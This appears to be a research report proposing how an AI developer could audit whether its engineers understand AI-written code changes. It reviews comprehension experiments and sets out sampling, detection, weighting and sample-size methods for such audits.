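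Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something slightly different, which was whether people learned to use an unfamiliar tool. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, through a crowd-work platform and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic, the AI developer whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the average scores as 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the others. (The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which would be 15 percentage points and not 17.)

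The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups had read plenty of code during the tasks, but people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The quiz didn't cover the participants' own programs, so it is weaker evidence of whether engineers understand a given change than of whether they could oversee the next one that uses the same library.

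Of these studies, only *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) repeated its test after a delay. First-year students worked on three introductory problems in C. One group could use ChatGPT, and the other could use web search without AI. At the end of the session, the 55 students included in the analysis answered ten open questions about their work without seeing their code. Three markers scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. The ChatGPT group averaged 41 per cent and the web search group 53 per cent. After 48 hours, the averages were 39 and 52 per cent, so the gap barely changed.

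In one question, students had to recall a line of their own code. Immediately after the session, 48 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 85 per cent of the others recalled one accurately. Two days later, 41 per cent of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Auditors needn't worry much about this failure, because engineers can open the file. The ChatGPT group spent 16 minutes on the problems and the others spent 24, so the lower scores may partly reflect less time with the code.

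| Experiment | Participants | Test | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 students, researchers and developers | Questions about their own code, with the code open | 87.5% (median) | 100% (median), no AI |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Finding planted faults | 80% | 88.5%, self-written code |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Fixed-option questions about their own code | 67% (mean of the four types) | 84%, limited chatbot |
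| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Quiz on a new library | 50% | 67%, no AI |
| Bergh and colleagues | 55 first-year students | Open questions from memory | 41% | 53%, no AI |

Scores with AI range from 41 to 87.5 per cent, a far wider spread than the gap within any one experiment, so the difficulty of the test affects the result more than the use of AI does. Participants did best when they could see the code and worst when they had to rely on memory.

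The type of question also seems to matter, though the evidence is thinner. Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked closed questions about which line does a certain thing, and open questions about the program's logic or the reasons for a choice. The loss with AI was statistically significant only for the open questions (odds ratio 0.45, interval 0.23 to 0.88). The estimate for closed questions was in the same direction (0.61, interval 0.34 to 1.08), and the intervals overlap so much that the experiment doesn't establish a difference between the two types. Still, together with the small gap on reading code and the lack of one on changed snippets, the result suggests that an audit will miss part of the loss if engineers can answer every question by reading a few lines carefully. Questions about purpose, debugging and reasons are more likely to reveal it.

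### Small studies with little or no difference

Oertel and colleagues cite two experiments that found no clear loss of comprehension. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing codebase, and found that GitHub Copilot improved their performance on the tasks but not their comprehension of the code. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI among 21 people, although the participants most steered by AI struggled with comprehension and with transferring what they had learned.

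Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, studied ten advanced students with industry experience as they tried to repair the user registration feature in a codebase of 35,000 lines. Three of the five students with ChatGPT succeeded, as did one of the five without it. Both groups showed all 25 of the problem-solving behaviours that the researchers looked for, such as forming hypotheses about the code. This is evidence that the students with ChatGPT still engaged in problem-solving, though they may not have understood the result.

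These studies don't contradict the larger ones, because an experiment with five people in each group would usually miss a gap as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. People may also learn a good deal about an existing codebase by finding their way around it, even if AI writes the new lines. That possibility is a reason for caution about the larger experiments, since engineers at an AI developer mostly work on existing codebases.

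### How much depends on the way people use AI

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants and sorted the AI users into six styles. People who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, those who began with a question or two and ended up delegating everything averaged 35, and those who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code averaged 24. People who used the other three styles did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, those who asked for explanations along with the code averaged 68, and those who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86.

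The last of these styles looks almost the same as full delegation until the follow-up questions begin, yet its average was more than twice as high. Only two people used it, though, and the largest of the six groups had seven. People also chose their own style, so the more capable or curious ones may have been more likely to ask questions.

Balepur and colleagues found a similar pattern among their agent users. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78 per cent on the comprehension questions, while those who let edits through by typing the next prompt averaged 62 per cent. The first group had also done better on a test of web programming before the experiment, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, they scored below the chatbot users, who averaged 84 per cent. Students who translated the requirements into technical terms in their prompts averaged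 74 per cent, while those who pasted them in averaged 65 per cent, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. Pasting accounted for 79 per cent of all prompts to the agent.

In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people took longer to find faults if they had kept more of the assistant's lines in their solution or copied more of the task description into their prompts. The effect was strongest when they did both. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self". People who rated themselves more proficient with AI tools were also slower to find the faults.

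These analyses are all exploratory, and none of the researchers assigned people to a style. Still, the differences between styles are often larger than the difference between using AI and not using it. Two teams with the same AI system could therefore have very different pass rates, and a developer would learn more from an audit if it recorded how each change was made as well as who was responsible for it.

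### Do people know when they don't understand?

Participants in these experiments had some idea of how much they understood, although research on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that self-ratings are unreliable. Oertel and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of their solutions from 1 to 5 before the fault-finding test. Each extra point was associated with about 20 per cent less time per fault. Among the students Balepur and colleagues tested, self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't.

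However, the ratings were too generous and too similar to replace a test. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, 27 of the 33 people who gave ratings scored their understanding of the AI-assisted code at 4 or 5, even though participants on average missed a fifth of the faults in it. Eighteen rated their understanding of AI-assisted and self-written code the same, 12 rated the self-written code higher and 3 rated it lower. When interviewed afterwards, all agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. About half had not applied that view to the code they had just produced, though some thought the difference was negligible for such a small task.

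These participants had no reason to exaggerate their understanding, but an engineer who has approved a change has already implied that they understand it and may find it awkward to rate themselves a 2.

### From students to staff at a frontier developer

Engineers at a leading AI developer are more skilled than most of these participants, which should raise their scores. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users' background knowledge of web programming strongly predicted their comprehension, though it made no difference to how well their websites worked. It is less clear whether skill closes the gap between people who use AI and people who don't. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI did better at every level of experience. When Martin-Lopez and colleagues looked at only the researchers and professional developers, the odds ratio was 0.55, almost the same as for all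 participants, but with 22 people the interval ran from 0.17 to 1.79, which is compatible with anything from a severe loss to a gain.

Engineers responsible for a change also have a stronger motive to understand it than study participants who will never see the code again. And they may know the surrounding system well, which would help them answer questions about how the change interacts with it.

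Other differences probably lower the scores. The participants wrote prompts for one or two small programs and answered questions almost at once, whereas an engineer may approve many changes and face questions about one of them weeks later. AI systems also do more of the work than a chat assistant does. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes how 14 people built software with AI. Their workflows included agent-written plans and a separate branch for each feature, followed by code generation, automatic tests and a pull request. Asked what they would do with more time, those who answered mentioned better planning, better prompts and more quality checks, but none mentioned writing more of the code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) concerns students whose agents write the specification as well as the code, which is even closer to full delegation. But the students rate their own knowledge of the code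 in a questionnaire, which can't replace a test.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than their chat assistant did, because people had to think about the task to write their questions to the assistant. The experiments also used models that were well behind the best of late 2026, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a version of Qwen3 that the researchers ran themselves. Oertel and colleagues note that a better model's code may need fewer corrections, so people would engage with it less, or it may be closer to what they expect, which would make it easier to follow. The master's students' results favour the more pessimistic view, but a dozen students are too few to confirm it.

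Martin-Lopez and colleagues suggest that if AI agents take over debugging and maintenance, developers may need a higher-level understanding that tests about particular lines of code don't measure. An engineer might then fail a fault-finding test and still know enough to decide whether a change should go ahead. This is a good reason for audits to include questions about design and consequences, but someone who can't say what a piece of code is for is unlikely to do well on those either.

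### What pass rate to expect

A group's pass rate depends on the pass mark as well as on its scores, so it can differ from the average score. In the results from Bergh and colleagues, for example, the ChatGPT group's average was 12 points lower than the other group's. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, a pass mark of 50 per cent would pass about 30 per cent of the ChatGPT group and 58 per cent of the others, a gap of 28 points.

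Suppose an audit asks five questions about each change, and an engineer's chance of answering each one correctly matches the score from one of the experiments. If the answers were independent of each other, the pass rates would be:

| Chance of a correct answer | Score it matches | Pass rate if four of five must be right | Pass rate if all five must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Shen and Tamkin's AI group | 19% | 3% |
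| 67% | Balepur and colleagues' agent users | 47% | 14% |
| 80% | Faults found in AI-assisted code, Oertel and colleagues | 74% | 33% |
| 87.5% | Median with AI, Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 88% | 51% |

In practice, someone who can answer one question about a change is more likely to be able to answer the rest, which would raise most of these figures, especially the lowest.

If engineers can look at the code and must get about four questions in five right, a pass rate of 40 to 80 per cent is a reasonable range to plan for. This is a judgement, not a forecast, and it assumes that the staff's greater skill roughly offsets the longer delay and heavier delegation. A pass mark that allows no mistakes, or a test from memory, could easily bring the rate below a third. A rate above 90 per cent would be reason to check whether the questions were too easy, as some of Martin-Lopez and colleagues'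 may have been.

The designer should also expect imperfect results for code that people wrote themselves. Participants without AI scored only 53 per cent on Bergh and colleagues' questions, and people missed more than a tenth of the faults in programs they had just written. If the developer still has enough recent changes written by people, the assessors could ask the responsible engineers the same kinds of question about a few of them. Without that comparison, a developer with a pass rate of 60 per cent can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

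## Which changes and which people should be selected?

A pass rate applies only to the changes that could have been selected. If a developer lists its tagged code but not its experiments, the pass rate provides no evidence about the experiments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) addresses part of this problem in detail. It proposes that embedded outside auditors question the people behind a piece of research, and that the developer hold back any release that depends on the research if those people can't explain it. Nobody has piloted the scheme. The auditors would use their judgement to choose much of what they examine, looking for important or novel work and signs of thin review. The paper also proposes making some audits random or stratified so that trends are meaningful, and only those audits could yield a pass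 rate.

### Finding out what AI made

Coding agents can leave several kinds of trace in a codebase's history. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) lists commits from an agent's own account, fixed phrases in the commit message, and a tool's name added to the developer's name. Many agents also add a co-author trailer, a line at the end of the message that credits the agent.

All of these are optional. Claude Code lets users replace its credit with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026). An agent can also commit through the developer's command line without identifying itself, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Even a correct trailer may be lost when someone squashes a pull request into a single commit, depending on how the merge message is put together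 (*Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026).

A sampling frame built from tags alone could miss most of the AI's work. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course and found no AI trailers; any sign of AI use was in ordinary prose. In public repositories of prominent AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by mid-2026, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. These percentages cover different codebases, so they can't be compared directly.

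Session logs, which record what people asked an agent to do and what it did, are a better source for a company that runs its own agents. They don't cover tools that staff use outside the logging system, and they don't show how much of the agent's draft remained after a person rewrote it.

Classifiers estimate authorship afterwards. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for files whose comments mention an AI tool. Rules that look for phrases such as "generated by" identified 4,882 commits as containing AI code, and a language model added 7,867 that the rules couldn't classify. In a manual check, the model was right on 85 of 100 positive cases and 93 of 100 negative ones. This method is good for collecting examples, but it can't find AI code that nobody declared.

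Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and tested whether detectors could still identify the agents' commits. Given one commit from an agent and one from a human, the detectors correctly ranked the agent's commit as more likely to be AI-made up to 86 per cent of the time. But because agents had made only 5.9 per cent of all the commits, at most a third of those the best detector flagged came from agents. The detectors relied mostly on long messages and large changes rather than the code.

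At a company where AI writes most of the code, it is safer to draw from a list of all changes than to rely on a detector to find the AI-made ones. A detector would look more precise there, but so would the assumption that AI wrote everything. With the full list, the assessors need to establish authorship only for the changes they draw. If AI made 80 per cent of all changes, a draw of 250 would contain about 200 to audit, and the other 50 could provide a comparison with human-written code. The engineers shouldn't settle authorship themselves, since they could easily avoid the audit by claiming to have written a change.

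### Listing experiments and decisions

The sampling frame, the list from which changes are drawn, could miss work that is poorly recorded. A merged pull request leaves a dated record with a name on it, but a decision to abandon an experiment may leave only a chat message. To find gaps in the list, a developer could compare it with *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a taxonomy of over sixty research tasks in six categories from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI suggests sorting a company's internal AI usage logs by task, which would also help to fill those gaps.

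| Category | Possible entry in the frame | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Scaling up one training recipe instead of another | Sign-off forms, planning documents |
| Design | A learning-rate schedule | Design notes, configuration files |
| Build | The retry rule for the data loader | Pull requests |
| Run | Restarting a crashed training run with new settings | Run logs, agents' session logs |
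| Analyse | The conclusion that a stricter data filter works better | Notebooks, write-ups |
| Communicate | Usually none of its own, but a memo may reveal a decision with no other record | Memos, chat |

Anthropic did something similar on a large scale for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This was a sample of tasks, not a full list of decisions, but it suggests that the records needed for such a list exist.

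The developer also has to decide how much AI involvement makes a change AI-made. On Epoch AI's 0-to-5 automation scale, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction at level 3, and completes most of the task from a high-level request at level 4. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's research and development (level 4), and that more than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above. The cut-off therefore determines whether the sampling frame covers about a quarter of the work or nearly all of it. Level 3 is the better starting point, because AI may write an entire change even when people closely direct the task. The developer can report level 4 changes separately.

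Staff may have a reason to play down the AI's part in major decisions, as Chan and colleagues warn in their proposal for a survey at sign-off. The sampling frame should therefore include every major decision, and the assessors should check the drafts and session logs for each one they sample.

The assessors can test whether the sampling frame is complete by picking large jobs from the cluster's usage records and looking for the matching experiments in the frame. This won't catch decisions not to run an experiment, and coverage of those decisions is likely to remain the weakest part of any frame.

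### What counts as one change?

A line of code is too small a unit to sample because nobody can explain it without the lines around it. A whole project is too big for one interview, and a single pass or fail would hide which parts people understood. A pull request is a convenient size, but its boundaries are arbitrary, and dividing the same work differently changes the pass rate.

The way a team divides its work into pull requests can change the pass rate even when nobody's understanding changes. Suppose a team accepts ten pieces of AI work, each 500 lines long, and understands six of them. With one pull request per piece, the pass rate is 60 per cent. If the team splits each of the six into five pull requests and leaves the other four whole, 30 of 34 pass, or 88 per cent. If it instead splits only the four it doesn't understand, 6 of 26 pass, or 23 per cent. Teams may split work without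 meaning to cheat, since careful engineers may prefer small pull requests. Splitting also makes each interview easier, because someone may be able to explain five fragments without knowing how they fit together.

Bodkin and colleagues avoid the problem by auditing a "contribution", which they define by its purpose and effect. A contribution may take hundreds of commits or agent runs. An explanation audit can adapt this by treating everything that served one request as one change, and fixing the grouping before drawing the sample. If a selected change is too large for an interview, the assessors can choose one component at random.

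Where grouping is impractical, the assessors can sample in proportion to size, so that a 500-line pull request is five times as likely to be selected as a 100-line one. In the example, the expected pass rate is then 60 per cent however the team splits its work, because 3,000 of the 5,000 lines belong to changes it understands. But the pass rate then measures the share of lines rather than the share of changes, and a thousand lines of plotting code are a hundred times as likely to be selected as a ten-line retry rule. Automatically generated files would distort the result further unless the developer excluded them or capped their weight.

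### Strata and weights

Risk is a better reason than length to give some changes a higher chance of selection. Suppose the frame holds 12,000 AI-made changes from one quarter, of which 800 are high-stakes because they affect training data, evaluations or security. A simple random sample of 200 would contain only about 13 high-stakes changes. The assessors therefore divide the frame into two strata and draw 140 ordinary changes and 60 high-stakes ones.

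| Stratum | In the frame | Drawn | Passed | Pass rate | Changes each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11,200 | 140 | 114 | 81% | 80 |
| High-stakes | 800 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 13.3 |

In total, 150 of the 200 pass, a raw rate of 75 per cent. This is too low as an estimate for the whole frame, because high-stakes changes make up 30 per cent of the sample but less than 7 per cent of the frame. The correct calculation weights each stratum by its real size:

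(11,200 × 114/140 + 800 × 36/60) ÷ 12,000 = (9,120 + 480) ÷ 12,000 = 80%

The developer should publish the 60 per cent pass rate for high-stakes changes beside the overall weighted rate of 80 per cent. The lower rate implies that the responsible engineers don't understand about 320 of the quarter's high-stakes changes. The overall rate barely reflects this, since it would still have been 76 per cent even if every high-stakes change had failed.

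A written rule should assign each change to a stratum before the draw. If engineers can choose the label, they may start labeling awkward changes as ordinary. The developer could add strata for different teams, but each stratum would have fewer interviews and a wider confidence interval. The same method works with a finer risk score that sets the chance of selection for each change individually. A change with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much in the average.

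Assessors may also want to investigate changes that look suspicious, but they should keep those results out of the pass rate.

### Whom to question

The person who prompted the AI knows what they wanted but may not have read the result. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

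A reviewer should have read the change, but many changes have no reviewer. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a preview of an index of agents' activity on GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5 per cent of 268 merged agent pull requests in July and August 2026. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that submitters had merged their own work in 78 per cent of merged agent pull requests, compared with 58 per cent of human ones. Both studies cover public code, and practices inside AI developers may differ.

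There is a strong reason to question the current owner, who will have to repair the change, but that person may have taken it over only recently. The team as a whole may know more than any of its members. Bodkin and colleagues allow for this by letting a contribution pass if, for each important aspect, at least one of the people responsible can answer questions about it. The organisation proposes who attends. The auditors check the names against the work's history, call in others if necessary and disregard anyone who had no part in the work.

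If the audit reports a pass rate, it is better to name one person for each change, because a team could otherwise send its best explainer to every interview. The responsible engineer should be whoever directed the AI and accepted its work, until somebody else formally takes over the change. If nobody directed the AI, the responsible engineer is the reviewer who approved the change or, if there was no such reviewer, the owner of the component. The developer should record the name when it accepts the change, before anyone knows which changes will be sampled.

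This leaves Storey's objection that understanding belongs to teams. When an engineer fails, the assessors can ask the rest of the team the same questions and publish a separate team pass rate. If the individual rate were 60 per cent and the team rate 85, the company would mostly need to change who is answerable for what. If both were 60, the problem would be more serious, because nobody else on the team could explain the changes either.

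### When there is nobody to question

Some of the chosen changes will have no owner, or an owner who has left or won't attend. Leaving these out of the rate would make the company look better because fewer people could answer for its changes. In the example, 26 ordinary and 24 high-stakes changes did not pass. Suppose 14 of the ordinary ones and 12 of the high-stakes ones failed only because nobody came to explain them. Dropping those would raise the pass rate to 114 of 126 (90 per cent) for ordinary changes and 36 of 48 (75 per cent) for high-stakes ones, and the weighted rate from 80 to 89 per cent.

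Dropping engineers who miss their interviews from the sample assumes that they would have done as well as those who attended. That is unlikely, since people who know they can't explain a change have the most reason to avoid the interview. Drawing substitutes doesn't fix this, because they too come only from changes whose engineers are willing to attend.

The right treatment depends on why the person is missing:

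- **No human reviewer.** This isn't a missing answer. The assessors question whoever directed the AI, or the component's owner. If there is neither, the change fails, because nobody answerable understands it.
- **Departed staff.** The assessors question the successor. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months to regain understanding of an important system before anyone builds on it further. That is a sensible deadline for repairing the gap, but the change still fails for now if the successor can't explain it.
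- **Refusals and repeated postponements.** These count as failures in the main figure. Bodkin and colleagues would label such a case "Unable to Assess" and impose the same restrictions as for a failure until the meeting takes place.
- **Illness or leave.** Here the answer really is unknown. The assessors should rearrange the interview if they can, and otherwise publish a range.

If all 26 absences in the example were due to illness, the pass rate could range from 80 per cent, if none of those engineers would have passed, to 91 per cent, if all of them would have. Dropping them from the sample gives 89 per cent, which is close to the top of that range.

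The assessors must not quietly excuse anyone either. In the scheme Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors may decide after some preparation that a contribution doesn't need an interview, unless they selected it at random.

### Making the draw checkable

A computer draws the sample from a seed, a number that determines the random-number generator's output. Anyone who can try several seeds can choose a convenient sample. Someone who knew which engineers would pass could draw 20 samples of 60 high-stakes changes and keep the one with the highest pass rate, which would typically be above 70 per cent when the true rate was 60 per cent.

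So neither the developer nor the assessors should choose the seed alone. They can use hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it:

1. The developer freezes the frame, including each change's stratum and responsible engineer, and deposits its hash with an outside body.
2. The assessors choose a secret number and deposit its hash too.
3. At a time announced in advance, both sides take a public random number that neither controls, such as a lottery result. The assessors combine it with their secret number to make the seed.
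4. The assessors run a drawing program that both sides agreed on beforehand.
5. After the interviews, the assessors reveal their number, and the outside body reruns the draw on the frozen frame.

The first step prevents the developer from deleting or relabelling changes once it knows which ones the seed selects. The public number prevents the assessors from controlling the selection, and their secret number prevents staff from working out in advance who will be questioned. A developer could repeat this every week or month to shorten the delay between merging a change and interviewing someone about it.

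The outside body needs to see the confidential frame, but the public needs only the hashes, the program and the number of changes in each stratum. A successful rerun proves the assessors drew the sample honestly from the frame. It can't reveal changes the developer left out of the frame, so the outside body should also repeat some of the searches through computing records and session logs.

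## How many changes must be tested?

The developer and the assessors have to agree on how many changes the drawing program will select before anyone runs it. The number depends on what they want to find out. Sixty interviews can give good evidence that engineers understand nearly all of a group of changes, but comparing ten teams fairly would take thousands. Sample-size formulas account for chance in which changes are selected, but not for scoring mistakes, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

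### Estimating the pass rate

Suppose the assessors draw a simple random sample of 200 changes, and the responsible engineers pass on 150 of them. The best estimate of the pass rate is 75 per cent. The usual textbook interval is 75 per cent plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or 6.0 percentage points, which gives 69.0 to 81.0 per cent.

This interval is easy to calculate but unreliable, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. It should contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 80 per cent, it does so 94.6 per cent of the time with 30 interviews but only 92.8 per cent with 98, so a larger sample can make it less reliable. After 20 passes in 20 interviews, it runs from 100 per cent to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty left.

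For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or one that Wilson published in 1927, and they find little difference between the good methods above 40 observations. Wilson's interval contains every true rate under which the observed result would be unsurprising. For X passes in n interviews, with p = X/n and z = 1.96, it is:

(X + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z√n ÷ (n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/4n)

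For 150 passes in 200, the midpoint is 151.92 ÷ 203.84, or 74.5 per cent, and the margin is 0.1360 × 0.4385, or 6.0 points, so the interval is 68.6 to 80.5 per cent. For 20 passes in 20, the interval is 83.9 to 100 per cent.

Researchers who test language models on small sets of questions have the same problem. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the textbook interval contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions. The paper also recommends Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one.

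| Interviews | Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 59.8% to 85.8% | 26 |
| 100 | 75 | 65.7% to 82.5% | 17 |
| 200 | 150 | 68.6% to 80.5% | 12 |
| 400 | 300 | 70.5% to 79.0% | 8 |
| 800 | 600 | 71.9% to 77.9% | 6 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many interviews. Two hundred interviews is a reasonable compromise for a quarterly audit, because it is enough to distinguish a company whose engineers understand three quarters of the AI's work from one whose engineers understand half. The estimates for individual strata are less precise. In the earlier example, 36 of 60 high-stakes changes passed, which gives an interval of 47 to 71 per cent, so the number of high-stakes changes that the engineers don't understand could be between about 230 and 420.

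### Why the size of the frame hardly matters

Auditing a fixed share of the changes, such as 1 per cent, gives a small company a poor estimate and a large one more precision than it needs. If the true pass rate is 75 per cent, a company with 1,200 changes would hold 12 interviews and have a margin of error of about 24 points either way. A company with 120,000 changes would hold 1,200 interviews and have a margin of 2.4 points. The Joint Commission's 10 per cent rule for patient records has the same weakness, although its minimum of 30 records reduces the problem.

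The number of changes to test depends little on the size of the frame, because each random draw has a 75 per cent chance of finding a change that passes whether 900 of 1,200 changes would pass or 90,000 of 120,000. A small frame helps only because the interviews cover a noticeable share of it. The finite-population adjustment accounts for this by multiplying the margin of error by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the number of changes in the frame and n is the number tested.

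| Changes in the frame | Interviews needed for a margin of 6 points |
|---|---|
| 400 | 134 |
| 1,200 | 172 |
| 12,000 | 197 |
| 120,000 | 200 |

This makes sampling attractive for a company whose AI systems produce more changes every quarter. If their output grew tenfold, from 12,000 changes to 120,000, the assessors would need only three more interviews. But the adjustment is valid only for statements about the changes in the sampling frame, so a developer should leave it out when using this quarter's result to predict the next quarter's.

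### Showing that failures are rare

A developer may want evidence that engineers understand nearly all of its most dangerous changes. If a share p of the changes would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n pass, the assessors reject any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The highest rate they cannot reject is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

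Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when they hadn't yet seen a particular complication in a group of more than 30 patients. If there are no failures in 60 interviews, the assessors can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent (4.9 by the exact formula). To lower the limit to 1 per cent, they need 299 interviews without a failure.

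A small stratum requires fewer tests. In a stratum of 600 changes, a failure rate of 1 per cent means six failures. The chance that 235 draws miss all six is (365 × 364 × 363 × 362 × 361 × 360) ÷ (600 × 599 × 598 × 597 × 596 × 595), or 4.99 per cent. With 234 draws it is 5.07 per cent, so 235 is the smallest sample that keeps the chance below 5 per cent.

A single failure in 60 raises the upper limit from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent, and a second raises it to 10.1. Even if engineers understood 99 per cent of the changes, 60 interviews would have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If the pass rate were 80 per cent, which seems from the experiments to be the top of the realistic range, the chance of 60 passes in a row would be less than two in a million. A developer should therefore reserve this test for strata where it has already made a serious effort to ensure that someone understands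 every change.

### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors often need to show that failures are rare, for example when they check whether the right person approved each invoice. They use attribute sampling, in which each item either complies or is a "deviation". PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, bases the sample size on three quantities:

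- the tolerable rate, which is the highest deviation rate the auditor could accept without relying less on the control;
- the rate the auditor expects to find;
- the acceptable risk of wrongly relying on the control, for which the standard suggests 5 to 10 per cent.

The standard suggests a tolerable rate of 5 per cent or less when the auditor depends heavily on the sample, and 10 per cent or more when other tests support it. Its worked example uses the rule of three again. If the tolerable rate is 5 per cent and the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may accept the control.

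The expected deviation rate has a large effect on the sample size. With a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of wrong acceptance, an auditor who expects no deviations needs 59 items. One who expects 1 per cent needs 93, and one who expects 2 per cent needs 181, because the sample has to allow for a few deviations.

GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, publishes a table in its *Financial Audit Manual* that makes the trade-off explicit. It assumes a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of wrong acceptance:

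| Items tested | Deviations allowed |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 105 | 2 |
| 132 | 3 |
| 158 | 4 |

According to GAO, these figures are within the range of examples in guidance from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It accepts 90 per cent confidence because auditors usually learn about a control in other ways too, such as watching staff use it. An AI developer will usually have much weaker additional evidence of what its engineers understand, so 95 per cent is the better choice for an explanation audit.

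The tolerable failure rate would also have to be much higher than 5 per cent for most changes. Suppose a developer sets a minimum pass rate of 80 per cent, tests 50 changes and allows up to 5 failures. If its true pass rate were exactly 80 per cent, it would meet this standard only 4.8 per cent of the time. But if its true pass rate were 90 per cent, it would still meet the standard only 62 per cent of the time. Testing 100 changes and allowing up to 13 failures would raise that chance to 88 per cent, while a developer with a true pass rate of 80 per cent would have a 4.7 per cent chance of meeting the standard.

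The PCAOB treats wrong rejection mainly as a matter of efficiency, since the auditor does some extra work and usually reaches the right conclusion. Wrong rejection could be more serious here, because a failed audit can delay a release under a scheme like the one Bodkin and colleagues propose. A company whose release was delayed by an unlucky sample would have good reason to distrust the next audit, so the extra 50 interviews are probably worth it.

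### Detecting a change between rounds

A developer that repeats the audit will want to know whether understanding is getting worse. This takes more interviews than a single estimate, because both rounds are uncertain. Suppose the true pass rate falls from 75 to 65 per cent, and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall (the test's "power") with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, each round needs:

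n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to (1.270 + 0.542)² ÷ 0.01, or 329 interviews. The number rises steeply for smaller falls:

| Pass rate falls from 75% to | Interviews per round |
|---|---|
| 55% | 89 |
| 62% | 200 |
| 65% | 329 |
| 70% | 1,251 |

With 200 interviews per round, the chance of detecting a ten-point fall is only about 59 per cent. A developer that can't run more interviews could pool its results by year. Comparing four quarterly rounds of 200 with the next four gives about a 76 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 75 to 69 per cent, although the warning comes much later.

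People often compare two rounds by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this is too strict. If 150 of 200 pass in one round and 130 of 200 in the next, the Wilson intervals are 68.6 to 80.5 and 58.2 to 71.3 per cent. These overlap, but the fall is statistically significant. The correct method, which Bowyer and colleagues set out, is to square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives the standard error of the difference. The interval for the fall is then about 1 to 19 points, so the pass rate probably did fall, but the change may have been trivial or very large.

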